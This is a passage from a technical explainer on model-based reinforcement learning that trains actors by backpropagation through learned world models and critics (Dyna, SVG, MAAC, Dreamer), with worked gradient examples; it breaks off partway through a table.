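# Actors trained by backpropagation through learned world models and critics

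## The parts of an agent that learns in imagination

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which an agent, typically a program that controls a robot or a game character, improves its behavior through trial and error. The trials ordinarily take place in the environment itself, but some agents also learn a model of the environment and practice inside that model. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) describes how a learned dynamics model generates trajectories, a learned reward model scores them, and the agent updates its behavior without consulting the real environment. Imagined practice is useful because real trials take time and wear out machinery, whereas a computer can run thousands of imagined ones in parallel.

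The best-known agents of this kind are the Dreamer series. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first one and tested it on 20 simulated control tasks where it received only camera images.

### States, rewards and returns

Such tasks are usually modeled as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a rule that assigns a reward, a single number, to each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that is relevant to predicting the future. A single camera image rarely meets that condition because it does not show velocities or anything out of view. Agents that work from images therefore compress their recent history into a latent state, a compact vector that represents the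 current situation.

A policy maps a state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17. At γ = 0, the agent would consider only the next reward. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a particular policy.

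When the policy is a neural network, improving it means changing its parameters, written θ. Let J(θ) be the expected return. The gradient ∇J(θ) lists how fast J rises or falls as each parameter increases, and gradient ascent repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient, θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where α sets the step size. J depends on the environment, whose rules the agent does not know, so the agent has to estimate the gradient from samples or compute it on a learned substitute for the environment.

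### What the agent learns, and from which data

Dreamer has four main learned parts, all of them neural networks. Two of these, the dynamics network and the reward predictor, make up the world model. The dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current latent state and the action, and the reward predictor outputs a reward for a latent state. In tasks that can stop early, the world model also includes a network that predicts the end of an episode. The agent trains the world model on recorded sequences of observations, actions and rewards from the real environment, along with an encoder that turns observations into latent states. In one version of Dreamer, the latent states must also contain enough information to reconstruct the camera images, because rewards alone may be too rare to teach the networks much about the scene.

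The other two parts are the actor, which is the policy network, and the critic, which estimates the return the current actor would collect starting from a given latent state. Imagined trajectories stop after a fixed number of steps, and without a critic the actor would learn to ignore rewards beyond the last step. The agent trains both parts on imagined trajectories alone.

Because the data is divided this way, real rewards affect Dreamer's actor only through what the reward predictor has learned from them. The critic is even further removed from real rewards, since its training targets combine predicted rewards with its own value estimates for later states.

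### Once round the loop

The agent begins by recording a few episodes of random behavior. It draws batches of short sequences from these records and adjusts the world model to predict them better. Then it freezes the world model and imagines a fixed number of steps forward from every latent state in the batch. At each step, the actor picks an action, the dynamics network predicts the next latent state, and the reward predictor predicts the reward. The imagined return is the discounted sum of the predicted rewards, plus the critic's estimate at the end. The agent changes the actor's parameters to raise this return and the critic's parameters to match it more closely. After a set number of updates, it runs the actor in the real environment for an episode, adding some random noise to the actions so that it keeps trying new things. It adds the episode to its records and repeats the process.

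Freezing the model while the actor trains prevents gradient ascent from raising the imagined return by inflating the predicted rewards without changing behavior. This could happen if the reward predictor and the actor were trained together on that objective, because the imagined return depends on the parameters of both. The actor can still steer toward states where the frozen predictor overestimates the reward.

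The last step of the loop provides a check on this. The actor runs in the real environment and earns its realized return, the discounted reward that the policy obtains there. If the actor has entered a region where the model is wrong, the new episode records what really happens, and the next round of fitting can correct the error. Not every agent collects new data this way. According to Murphy, Dreamer 4 learned its world model from 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play and then trained its policy purely in imagination, so the policy's own mistakes never became new training data.

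### Planning in advance or on the spot

An agent with a world model can do without an actor by using a decision-time planner, which searches for a good action each time the agent has to act. PlaNet, the predecessor of Dreamer, did this with the cross-entropy method. The planner draws many random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, runs each one through the model, keeps those with the highest predicted return, fits a new distribution to them and repeats. The agent takes the first action of the resulting plan, observes what happens and starts a new search.

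Dreamer's actor, by contrast, is an amortized policy. Its weights store the result of optimization done beforehand over many states, so choosing an action takes only one pass through the network. The difference is clearest in how much computation each decision takes. *LePlanner* (2026) compares a trained controller with cross-entropy search and finds that they differ in this respect rather than in success rate.

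Murphy notes that a planner can tailor its choice to the present state, while an amortized policy must generalize from the states it trained on. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) adds that a planner can adapt at once to a new goal and can use extra computation, but is exposed to the model's errors again at every step. Some agents combine planning with a policy. MuZero, a game-playing program, searches a tree of possible moves at each turn and trains a policy network toward the outcome of the search. The network then guides later searches.

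### Scores from the model or derivatives of it

Optimizers also differ in what they use from the model. Suppose that an actor steers an imagined car. One option is to treat the model as a simulator, trying several steering angles and making those with higher imagined returns more likely. The REINFORCE estimator works this way. It raises the probability of sampled actions whose returns are above a baseline, and it uses only the returns from the model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that methods of this sort need not depend on the model's internal structure. The model therefore does not have to be differentiable.

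If the model is a neural network, the agent can also use the chain rule to calculate how fast the imagined return changes with the steering angle, through every later state, reward and value that the angle affects. From a single imagined trajectory, it can then estimate, for each action, which way to turn the wheel and roughly how much a small turn would gain. This is backpropagation through the model, and the first Dreamer trained its actor this way. The method relies on the slopes of the learned functions as well as their values. Hafner and colleagues observed that earlier work had commonly avoided derivatives to be more robust to model errors.

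The choice between an actor and a planner is independent of the choice between scores and derivatives, and all four combinations exist. The first Dreamer trains an actor with derivatives of the model. Later Dreamer agents train one with REINFORCE, which uses scores. PlaNet plans with scores, and *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) lists planners that improve their action sequences by gradient descent through the model. PlaNet and the first Dreamer differ in both choices, so comparing them doesn't isolate what backpropagation contributes.

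### From Dyna to World Models

The main ideas are more than thirty years old. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* presented Dyna, an architecture with a policy, an evaluation function (a critic, in current terms) and a learned world model. At each step the policy picks an action, and either the world or the model returns a next state and a reward. Dyna strengthens the tendency to take that action if the outcome is better than the evaluation function predicted, and weakens it if the outcome is worse. The world model is "only sampled, not examined directly", so the policy learns from scores of sampled outcomes rather than from gradients passed back through the model. Unlike Dreamer, Dyna applies the same update to real and imagined experience.

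Sutton tested the system on a 6-by-9 maze with a reward only at the goal, using 0, 10 or 100 imagined steps for each real one. With 100 imagined steps, the system had generally found the optimal path by its fourth trip, far sooner than with none. In another experiment, he blocked the short path after 1,000 time steps and opened a longer one. The version of Dyna described above earned almost no reward over the next 2,000 steps, but two other versions, which learned a value for each action instead of a separate policy, found the new route after about 800. All three used a learned model and ten imagined steps per real step, so an outdated model cannot fully explain the first version's poor result. Sutton's companion article, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, stresses that execution is fully reactive, with no planning between perception and action, which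 means the policy is amortized.

Control engineers were already using derivatives around the same time. In *Neural Networks for Self-Learning Control Systems*, Nguyen and Widrow taught a network, the controller, to back a simulated trailer truck up to a loading dock. They first trained a second network, the emulator, to predict the truck's next position from its current position and the steering signal. They needed the emulator because they could not backpropagate the error through the truck itself. Then they let the controller back the truck up, measured how far from the dock it ended, and passed that error backward through the emulator, step by step, to calculate how each steering signal should have changed. Training took about 20,000 backups, in 16 lessons of increasing difficulty.

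Nguyen and Widrow took the final error from the truck's actual motion and used the emulator only for the derivatives. A faulty emulator could therefore send the correction in the wrong direction, but it could not make a missed dock count as a success. Dreamer lacks this safeguard when it trains in imagination, because the states, scores and derivatives all come from learned networks.

*PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) used derivatives to train policies for physical machines from very little data. It learned to swing up and balance a pole on a real cart from 17.5 seconds of experience. It has no critic. It predicts a distribution of future states, computes the expected cost and differentiates that cost with respect to the policy's parameters. *PILCO* mainly addresses what it calls model bias, the built-in assumption that a learned model resembles the real system closely enough. Many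 functions can fit a small data set, and if an agent commits to one of them, its predictions away from the data are essentially arbitrary but "claimed with full confidence". *PILCO* therefore uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction, and carries this uncertainty forward through the whole trajectory.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) extended training in imagination to video games. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a small controller inside a learned model of a shooting game, then transferred it to the game itself. They improved the controller with an evolution strategy, which tries many parameter settings, scores each by a full run, and shifts toward the better ones. They did not differentiate the model, although it was a neural network. Evolution strategies work well only up to a few thousand parameters, which is why the controller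 was small. A year later, Dreamer used a much larger actor, added a critic, and trained the actor with gradients through the model.

The main worry about all these agents is that they optimize the actor for predicted results rather than actual ones. Training pushes the actor toward behavior that the learned world model and critic rate highly, and their predictions may be wrong for exactly that behavior.

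Timor and colleagues derive an upper limit, for deterministic environments, on how far a policy's imagined return can differ from its realized return. If the dynamics are exact and the reward predictor is never off by more than ε, the gap is at most ε/(1 − γ). With a discount γ of 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can therefore add up to a gap of 1. Errors in the dynamics add a second term, which grows as the dynamics, reward and policy become more sensitive to small changes in their inputs. The limit held in all 525 cases tested, but in the median case it was about 65 times the true gap. Those tests scored given policies in deliberately perturbed models. An actor trained to seek high predictions may well come closer to the limit than the median case did.

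## Value gradients through a learned model and critic

In *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*, Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2015) derived a gradient for training an actor by backpropagation through a learned model, and extended it to partly random worlds and policies. They introduced a family of methods called SVG, and Dreamer's actor training is a later member of that family.

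### Differentiating the Bellman equation

The derivation starts from the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the next reward and the discounted value of the state that follows. Suppose for now that nothing is random. The actor picks the action a = π(s; θ), the dynamics lead to the next state s′ = f(s, a), and

V(s) = r(s, a) + γV′(s′)

where V′ is the value function one step later. A change in θ affects V(s) through the reward for this action, through the state that the action leads to, and through all the later actions, which the actor chooses with the same θ. The chain rule gives a term for each:

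∂V/∂θ = (∂r/∂a)(∂a/∂θ) + γ(∂V′/∂s′)(∂s′/∂a)(∂a/∂θ) + γ∂V′/∂θ

The formula contains ∂V′/∂s′, the change in the next state's value when that state shifts slightly. To get it, one differentiates the Bellman equation with respect to the state:

∂V/∂s = ∂r/∂s + (∂r/∂a)(∂a/∂s) + γ(∂V′/∂s′)[∂s′/∂s + (∂s′/∂a)(∂a/∂s)]

A change in s affects the reward and the next state both directly and through the action, because the actor's action depends on s. When states and actions are vectors, derivatives such as ∂s′/∂s are Jacobian matrices.

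The agent evaluates the two formulas backward along a trajectory. The last step has no future value, so only the reward terms remain. Each earlier step uses the results of the step after it, so ∂V/∂θ at the first step is the gradient for the whole trajectory.

An agent with a critic can estimate ∂V′/∂s′ by differentiating the critic at s′, instead of backpropagating through the rest of the trajectory. Each step then contributes (∂r/∂a)(∂a/∂θ) + γ(∂V′/∂s′)(∂s′/∂a)(∂a/∂θ), and the policy gradient is the sum of these contributions over the trajectory.

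### One step by hand

Suppose the state s is a single number, and the agent's task is to keep it close to zero with little effort. The actor outputs the action a = θs, the model predicts the next state s′ = s + a, and the reward is r = −0.1a². The critic estimates the value of the next state as V(s′) = −s′². The current state is s = 1, the discount is 0.9, and θ is currently −0.5.

The actor chooses a = −0.5, so the next state is 0.5. The estimated return is −0.1 × 0.25 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.25. The slopes are

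- reward with respect to action: ∂r/∂a = −0.2a = 0.1
- critic with respect to next state: ∂V/∂s′ = −2s′ = −1
- next state with respect to action: ∂s′/∂a = 1
- action with respect to parameter: ∂a/∂θ = s = 1

and the gradient is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) × 1 × 1 = 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

The 0.1 comes from the effort penalty and favors a weaker action, while the −0.9 comes from the critic and favors a stronger push toward zero. The critic's term is larger, so gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 lowers θ from −0.5 to −0.58, which improves the estimated return from −0.25 to about −0.19. The best value of θ is −0.9, where the two terms cancel.

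### Randomness as an input

Most policies that explore are random, and so are many environments. This is a problem for the chain rule, because "draw an action from this distribution" is not a function that one can differentiate. Heess and colleagues solved it with reparameterization, a technique that researchers had recently applied to generative models. Instead of drawing the action from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent draws a number η from a standard bell curve and computes

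a = μ(s; θ) + σ(s; θ)η

The actions have the same distribution as before, but all their randomness now comes from η, which does not depend on θ. For a fixed η, the action is a differentiable function of θ. The environment's next state can be written the same way, as s′ = f(s, a, ξ), where ξ is a second noise variable. The Bellman equation then becomes an average over η and ξ. Since the noise distributions do not depend on θ or s, the derivative of this average is the average of the derivatives. So the agent applies the two formulas above to each draw of the noise and averages the results.

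Suppose the actor in the example adds noise with σ = 0.1. If η = 1, the action is −0.4 and the gradient is −1.0. If η = −1, the action is −0.6 and the gradient is −0.6. The mean gradient is still −0.8. The agent can also differentiate with respect to σ and so learn how random its actions should be. In this example the average derivative with respect to σ is −2σ, so training would shrink the noise to zero, because randomness only lowers the reward.

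### Slopes from the model, states from the world

The agent gets the derivatives of the dynamics, ∂s′/∂s and ∂s′/∂a, from its learned model. It can evaluate them along an imagined trajectory, produced by running the actor inside the model, or at the states and actions recorded in a real trajectory.

Heess and colleagues took states from real trajectories and used their model only for derivatives, as Nguyen and Widrow did with the emulator in their truck experiment. Unlike Dreamer, the algorithms of Heess and colleagues do not train a reward predictor.

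A modified version of the example shows the benefit of this choice. Suppose the learned model predicts s′ = s + a − 0.6, which has the right slope but is always off by 0.6. The imagined next state is then −0.1 instead of 0.5. The critic's slope there is 0.2, so the gradient is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which has the wrong sign. If the actor followed this gradient until it converged, θ would settle at −0.36. In this one-step example of model exploitation, the imagined return would rise from −0.034 to −0.014, while the realized return, which here includes the critic's value of the true next state, would fall from −0.25 to −0.38. With the real next state of 0.5, the same model gives the correct gradient of −0.8.

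Evaluating the gradient at real states does not correct errors in the model's slopes. If the model had learned s′ = s − a, its slope with respect to a would be −1, and the gradient at the real next state would be 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0, again in the wrong direction.

When the agent imagines a trajectory, it samples the noise itself and so has its value. A recorded trajectory contains only s, a and s′, but the gradients may depend on the noise, so the noise has to be inferred afterward. It can be sampled from p(η, ξ | s, a, s′), the distribution of noise that would explain the observed action and next state. By Bayes' rule, this gives the same joint distribution as sampling the noise first and then computing the action and next state. For a policy with Gaussian noise, η = (a − μ)/σ.

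This is also why the model should be probabilistic. A deterministic model predicts a single next state, and if the real one differs, the theory cannot account for the difference. A probabilistic model can assign some probability to the observed state and treat the difference as noise. In the faulty model above, the agent would attribute the missing 0.6 to the noise ξ. When the noise is simply added to the prediction, as in the models used in the SVG experiments, it doesn't affect the model's Jacobians, so the agent doesn't need to infer ξ.

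### How many steps before the critic takes over

The number in the name of an SVG method is the number of model steps it differentiates before a critic takes over. SVG(∞) has no critic. After each episode, the agent refits its model to all the data so far, runs the backward calculation over the entire episode, and updates the actor once before collecting another. The calculation multiplies the model's Jacobians together, so errors in the slopes can compound, as prediction errors do in a forward rollout. Heess and colleagues scaled down any gradient above a set length, which was necessary mainly for SVG(∞).

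SVG(1) uses the model for a single step and then takes the critic's slope at the observed next state, as in the worked example. Because it needs only single transitions, not whole episodes, it can learn from old data. The current actor might no longer choose the recorded action, so the agent multiplies each transition's contribution by an importance weight. This weight is the probability of the action under the current actor divided by its probability under the actor that took it. Heess and colleagues capped the weights at 5 in most tasks because a few very large ones could dominate the update. They call the version that replays old transitions SVG(1)-ER.

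SVG(0) uses no model. Its critic estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and following the actor afterward, and the update is (∂Q/∂a)(∂a/∂θ). In the example, Q(s, a) = −0.1a² − 0.9(s + a)², and its slope at a = −0.5 is again −0.8. The action still affects the return through the next state, but the critic has to learn that effect as part of Q.

This update closely resembles one for deterministic policies. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that the gradient of such a policy's expected return is the average of (∂Q/∂a)(∂a/∂θ) over the states that the policy visits. Surprisingly, the formula needs no extra term even though changing the policy also changes which states it visits. They also proved that the ordinary gradient for random policies approaches this one as the randomness goes to zero. SVG(0) applies the same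 idea to random policies. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) made the deterministic version work with large networks by storing past transitions for reuse and computing the critic's targets with a slowly changing copy of the networks.

The theorem requires the true Q. Silver and colleagues warn that an update computed with a learned critic may not follow the true gradient, or even point in a direction that increases expected return. They describe a restricted class of critics that avoids the problem, but the large networks in later agents are not in that class. An actor can therefore receive bad derivatives even if the agent has no world model.

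### Weakened models and weakened critics

One SVG experiment compares differentiating along real trajectories with differentiating along imagined ones. In a simulated task, the policy moves a "hand" that pulls a ball by a spring, while gravity and random forces act on the ball. The agent has to bring both to one of two randomly chosen target configurations, and the reward comes only at the end, after 1,000 steps. SVG(∞), which uses real trajectories, learned the task easily. An otherwise identical version that used trajectories simulated by the learned model made little progress. Heess and colleagues call this version a planner, but it trains an actor in imagination, as Dreamer does, and does not search at decision time. They attribute its failure to prediction errors that accumulated until the simulated trajectories were highly inaccurate. REINFORCE also did very poorly on this task.

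The result supports using real trajectories about as strongly as one experiment can, but it is an extreme case. The version that failed used the model to predict 1,000 consecutive steps without a critic, whereas its successors predict only a few steps and then use a critic to estimate the remaining return.

Heess and colleagues then deliberately weakened the learned model for a simulated three-link swimmer, reducing it from 20 hidden units per state dimension to 10 and then to 5. With 20 units, both SVG(∞) and SVG(1) learned to swim to the goal, and SVG(∞) may have had a slight advantage. With the smaller models, SVG(∞) performed much worse, while SVG(1) was unaffected even at 5 units. Both methods used real states, so errors in the model's predicted states cannot have directly caused the difference. SVG(∞) probably did worse because it multiplies the model's inaccurate derivatives over a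 whole episode, while SVG(1) uses them only once.

On a cart-pole task, Heess and colleagues weakened the critic instead, cutting its first layer from 200 units to 100 and then 50. SVG(1) lost less performance than the deterministic policy gradient, whose critic must represent Q without a model. They presume that the dynamics model partly compensated for the smaller critic. A model and a critic can therefore compensate for each other's weaknesses to some extent. However, both experiments shrank a network, which made it worse everywhere. Neither tested a network that is accurate on familiar states but badly wrong on unfamiliar ones, which is the kind of error an actor could learn to exploit.

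SVG(1)-ER also solved harder simulated tasks, including reaching, gripping, running and walking. A one-legged robot trained with random disturbances of 5% of its maximum joint torque withstood disturbances of up to 25%. The walking policies earned high rewards, but policies with similar rewards did not always walk equally well.

### The move to imagined trajectories

Real trajectories limit how much an actor can practice, because each recorded transition shows the outcome of only one action, chosen by an earlier version of the actor. SVG(∞) discards each episode after one update, and SVG(1)-ER has to correct for the outdated actions with importance weights. Clavera, Fu and Abbeel (2020), in *Model-Augmented Actor-Critic*, point out that these weights raise the variance of the gradient. If the current actor instead starts from a recorded state and acts inside the model, the agent needs no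 weights and can try any number of actions from that state. However, the actor then depends on the model's predictions as well as its derivatives.

*Imagined Value Gradients* (Byravan, Springenberg and colleagues, 2019) made this change for a simulated robot arm that observed two blocks through two cameras. Its agent, IVG, encodes a few observations into a latent state of 128 numbers, then predicts five steps ahead with a deterministic dynamics network. IVG also learns its reward predictor, so every derivative in its gradient comes from a learned network.

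IVG has two safeguards against model errors. It computes the gradient for every horizon from one step to five and averages the results, which gives less weight to the later, less reliable states. It also penalizes actions that stray from a fixed normal distribution. Byravan and colleagues added the penalty because they found that even the averaged gradient tended to exploit errors in the dynamics, rewards and values.

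IVG learned to lift a block about as fast as strong model-free methods, and to stack one block on another about twice as fast. When Byravan and colleagues extended the horizon to 20 steps, the agent learned with averaging but failed completely without it. They also trained the same networks without using the model for the actor's gradient. This version learned to stack more slowly, so IVG's advantage did not come only from better latent states.

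Byravan and colleagues also reused a model from one task on another. With a model learned from stacking the blue block, IVG learned to lift the red block about four times as fast as a leading model-free method. They then used the same model with a REINFORCE-style estimator and a cross-entropy planner on the task of stacking the red block. The estimator took much longer than IVG and reached a worse result, even though it used 100 imagined trajectories where IVG used one. The planner failed to stack the block at all, which they suggest may be because it lacked IVG's penalty and exploited the model too heavily.

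### Choosing the horizon

Clavera and colleagues treated the number of imagined steps, H, as a choice about which learned part to trust. Their agent, MAAC, maximizes the expected value of

r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + … + γᴴ⁻¹r(s_H−1) + γᴴQ(s_H, a_H)

where s₀ comes from real or imagined data and the model supplies the later states. At H = 0 everything depends on the critic, as in SVG(0). As H grows, more depends on the model. They proved an upper limit on the error of the resulting gradient:

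gradient error ≤ c₁(H)ε_f + c₂(H)ε_Q

Here ε_f is the largest error in the model's slopes along the trajectory, and ε_Q is the error in the critic's slope at the end. The factors c₁ and c₂ depend on the horizon and on how sharply the functions bend. Prediction errors have no separate term because gradient ascent uses only the slopes of the objective. They enter indirectly through ε_f, which measures the difference between the model's slope at the imagined state and the true slope at the real state, and so grows if the imagined trajectory drifts from the real one. SVG avoids this part of the error by using real states.

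Clavera and colleagues tested the theory on a simple system where they could calculate the exact gradient. With a learned model, the gradient error first fell as H increased, because the discount reduced the influence of the critic's error, and then rose as model errors came to dominate. On standard simulated robots, MAAC taught the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner confined to a plane, to run near-optimally in just over 50 episodes. Earlier model-based methods needed at least twice as many. Setting H to 0 severely reduced performance.

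MAAC also learned faster than SVG(1), but it averages over several models, has two critics, gets a bonus for keeping its actions random and differentiates through more than one step. Any of these differences could explain the faster learning, so the result does not show that imagined trajectories are better than real ones.

In *On the model-based stochastic value gradient for continuous reinforcement learning*, Amos, Stanton and colleagues (2020) investigated how simple such an agent could be. They noticed that soft actor-critic, a popular method without a world model, already updates its actor with SVG(0) plus a bonus for randomness. Their agent, SAC-SVG(H), adds H imagined steps to the actor's gradient and keeps the rest of soft actor-critic. It has a single deterministic dynamics network rather than an ensemble, and its critic learns only from real transitions. The table gives the mean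 return over ten runs on four simulated robots after 200,000 real steps. The row for zero imagined steps is soft actor-critic.

| Imagined steps | Ant | Hopper | Cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 511 | 2,180 | 6,515 | 1,265 |
| 1 | 3,691 | 1,594 | 6,890 | −292 |
| 2 | 4,473 | 2,852 | 8,752 | 448 |
| 3 | 3,833 | 2,024 | 9,220 | 878 |
| 4 | 2,897 | 2,062 | 8,175 | 1,852 |
| 5 | 3,222 | 609 | 6,129 | 1,309 |
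| 10 | 1,389 | −2,511 | 2,477 | −2,328 |

Results often varied by more than 1,000 between runs, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, the best horizon is between two and four steps for every robot, and ten steps are much worse. With two imagined steps, the agent also learned to make a simulated humanoid run, a task that most model-based agents of the time could not solve.

Amos and colleagues also tried using imagined steps from the model to compute the critic's training targets. This worked up to a certain point in training, then performance gradually declined. They think this happened because the store of past data kept growing, so the model trained less and less on recent transitions and its errors increased. They conclude that value learning can be much more sensitive to model error than the actor's update. This could be a problem for agents like Dreamer, which train both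 actor and critic in imagination.

Model errors that build up over the imagined trajectory may contribute to the poor results at ten steps, but they are at most part of the reason for keeping the horizon short. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself, which makes no errors. They added imagined steps to the actor's gradient in soft actor-critic, much as SAC-SVG(H) does, on five control tasks. Even with the simulator, long horizons could harm learning, and some runs ended early because the gradients exploded. On average, the actor did slightly better with the learned model than with the simulator.

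### States from a simulator

None of these studies compared real with imagined trajectories while keeping the rest of a modern agent the same. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2025), in *First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation*, observe that later work largely overlooked the idea behind SVG(∞), and that SAC-SVG(H) dropped it without testing it. They revived it for robots that train in a fast physics simulator. In their method, DMO, the simulator produces every state, and a learned model supplies only the derivatives at those states. DMO differentiates through short stretches instead of entire episodes, and its critic learns from the simulator's trajectories.

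DMO reached its final performance in fewer than 4 million simulated steps, less than a tenth of what PPO, a standard model-free method, required. It also beat an updated version of MAAC that trained its critic in the same way. Of these comparisons, the one with MAAC comes closest to a fair test of where to evaluate the gradient, and the result favors evaluating it at states that the model did not predict. Amigo and colleagues then ran DMO's policies on a real four-legged robot, which walked on all fours and balanced on its front legs.

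The approach does not remove the difficulties with long chains of derivatives. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) lists unstable or exploding gradients as a main challenge for methods that differentiate through trajectories, especially when a robot makes contact with objects. DMO also needs new simulator trajectories for every actor update. An agent that must do most of its learning between rare interactions with the real environment cannot get new trajectories that often, so it has to take its states from the model as well.

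## How the first Dreamer agent trains its actor

Dreamer trains its actor on imagined steps that start from recorded experience. For each update, Hafner and colleagues drew 50 recorded sequences of 50 steps and turned every step into a latent state. From each of these 2,500 states, the agent imagined 15 steps forward, for a total of 37,500 imagined steps per update. The agent made 100 updates between episodes. Each episode lasted 1,000 simulator steps and each action lasted two, so an episode contained 500 decisions. The actor therefore trained on about 7,500 imagined steps for every decision in the environment.

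### From images to latent states

Dreamer's world model is a recurrent state-space model, a design that Hafner and colleagues took over from PlaNet. Its latent state s has two parts. One is a memory h, which a recurrent network updates at each step without any randomness. The other is a vector z of 30 numbers, which the model draws from a bell-shaped distribution. The memory carries information over many steps, while z represents what the past leaves uncertain. To predict a step, the model computes

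hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ = m(hₜ) + d(hₜ)ξₜ

where f, m and d are neural networks and ξₜ is standard Gaussian noise. When the agent encodes a recorded sequence, it also has the camera image for each step. It then computes z with a second pair of networks, which take both hₜ and the image as inputs. In imagination there are no images, so the agent uses the formula above.

The agent trains the world model to reconstruct the images, to predict the recorded rewards, and to minimize the difference between the distributions of z computed with and without the image. The last objective is important for the actor because the reward predictor learns from latent states that contain information from the current image, but during imagination it has to predict rewards for states computed without one. If the two kinds of state differed too much, these predictions would be unreliable even if the predictor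 fitted the recorded data perfectly.

Hafner and colleagues illustrated the model's accuracy on two recordings it had not trained on. Given the first five images and then only the actions, the model accurately predicted the next 45 steps. However, those actions came from the recordings, while an actor in training chooses its own actions, which may be rare in the recorded data.

"Dream to Control" also compares three ways to train the latent states. Reconstructing images worked best on most tasks. A contrastive method, which trains the latent states so that each can be matched to its own image among others, solved about half of the tasks, and predicting rewards alone was not enough. The actor was trained the same way each time, so its success depends heavily on what the latent state contains.

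### Imagining forward

At each imagined state, the actor outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the agent computes the action as

a = tanh(μ(s; θ) + σ(s; θ)η)

where η is standard Gaussian noise. This is the reparameterization that Heess and colleagues used, with the function tanh added to keep every action between −1 and 1. The slope of tanh is 1 − a², so it is 1 in the middle of the range but only 0.02 at a = 0.99. An action close to its limit therefore contributes almost nothing to the actor's gradient.

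The model computes the next latent state from the current one and the action, and the process repeats. Since the model computes z as a mean plus scaled noise, the imagined trajectory is a differentiable function of the actor's parameters once the noise is fixed.

When actions are discrete, such as the buttons in a video game, a small change in θ either leaves the chosen action the same or switches it abruptly, so Dreamer uses a straight-through gradient, which treats the sample as if it were its probability vector. In the original code, Hafner implemented this by replacing the sample x with x + p − sg(p), where p is the vector of action probabilities and sg ("stop gradient") leaves a number unchanged but makes the program treat it as a constant when computing derivatives. The expression therefore has the value of x but the derivative of p. The resulting gradient is biased because the model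 receives only the sampled action, never the blend of actions that p describes.

### The lambda-return

Call the imagined states s₀ to s_H, where H = 15. For each state, the reward predictor gives a reward rₜ and the critic gives a value vₜ. The agent could estimate the return from s₀ by adding up n predicted rewards and then letting the critic take over:

G⁽ⁿ⁾ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿvₙ

As with the horizon in MAAC, a larger n shifts reliance from the critic to the model. Dreamer does not commit to a single n. Its lambda-return is a weighted average of all the estimates:

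G₀ = (1 − λ)(G⁽¹⁾ + λG⁽²⁾ + … + λᴴ⁻²G⁽ᴴ⁻¹⁾) + λᴴ⁻¹G⁽ᴴ⁾

At λ = 0 only the one-step estimate remains, and at λ = 1 only the longest one. Hafner and colleagues set λ to 0.95, which gives the one-step estimate 5% of the weight and the 15-step estimate 49%.

The agent needs a return for every imagined state, not just the first. It can compute them all in one backward pass, starting from G_H = v_H:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λGₜ₊₁]

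In tasks that can stop early, the world model's prediction of whether the episode continues replaces the constant γ.

Although almost half of the weight goes to the longest estimate, most of the return can still come from the critic. Suppose the agent receives the same reward at every step forever and all the predictions are correct. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the predicted rewards then make up only about 10% of G₀, and the critic's values make up the rest. The critic's share of the actor's gradient may be quite different, because the gradient depends on the slopes of the predicted rewards and values rather than their totals.

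### The two losses

The actor and the critic train on the same imagined trajectories. Written as quantities to minimize, and averaged over all trajectories, their losses are

actor loss = −(G₀ + G₁ + … + G_H)

critic loss = ½ Σₜ (v(sₜ; ψ) − sg(Gₜ))²

where ψ stands for the critic's parameters. The stop-gradient in the critic's loss is there because Gₜ contains the critic's own estimates for later states. Without it, gradient descent could also reduce the error by moving those later estimates toward the earlier one, when the aim is to correct the earlier one.

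The actor's loss includes the return from every imagined state, so distant rewards count several times. For example, r₁₀ is part of eleven returns, from G₀ to G₁₀, and r₁ is part of two. As a result, r₁₀ has about four times the weight of r₁ in the sum of returns, though it has only a little over half the weight of r₁ in G₀ alone. The first action affects both rewards, so its gradient depends heavily on the later imagined states, where prediction errors have had more time to accumulate.

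Hafner and colleagues, like Heess and colleagues, scaled down gradients above a set length. They did not need a bonus for random actions or a slowly changing copy of the critic, though both are common in related agents.

### How an early action affects the return

The earlier example, where an actor tries to keep a number close to zero, can be extended to show every route from an action to the return. As before, s′ = s + a, a = θs, θ = −0.5 and s₀ = 1, with no noise. Dreamer's reward predictor takes only the state as input, so let r = −s², and let the critic be v = −2s². Suppose there are two imagined steps, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. The actor chooses a₀ = −0.5 and then a₁ = −0.25, which leads to s₁ = 0.5 and s₂ = 0.25. The lambda-return is

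G₀ = r₀ + 0.45r₁ + 0.45v₁ + 0.405v₂ = −1.39

The first reward, r₀, depends only on the starting state, which the action cannot change. The action affects the other three terms through four routes:

| Route | Contribution to the slope of G₀ with respect to a₀ |
|---|---|
| a₀ → s₁ → predicted reward r₁ | −0.45 |
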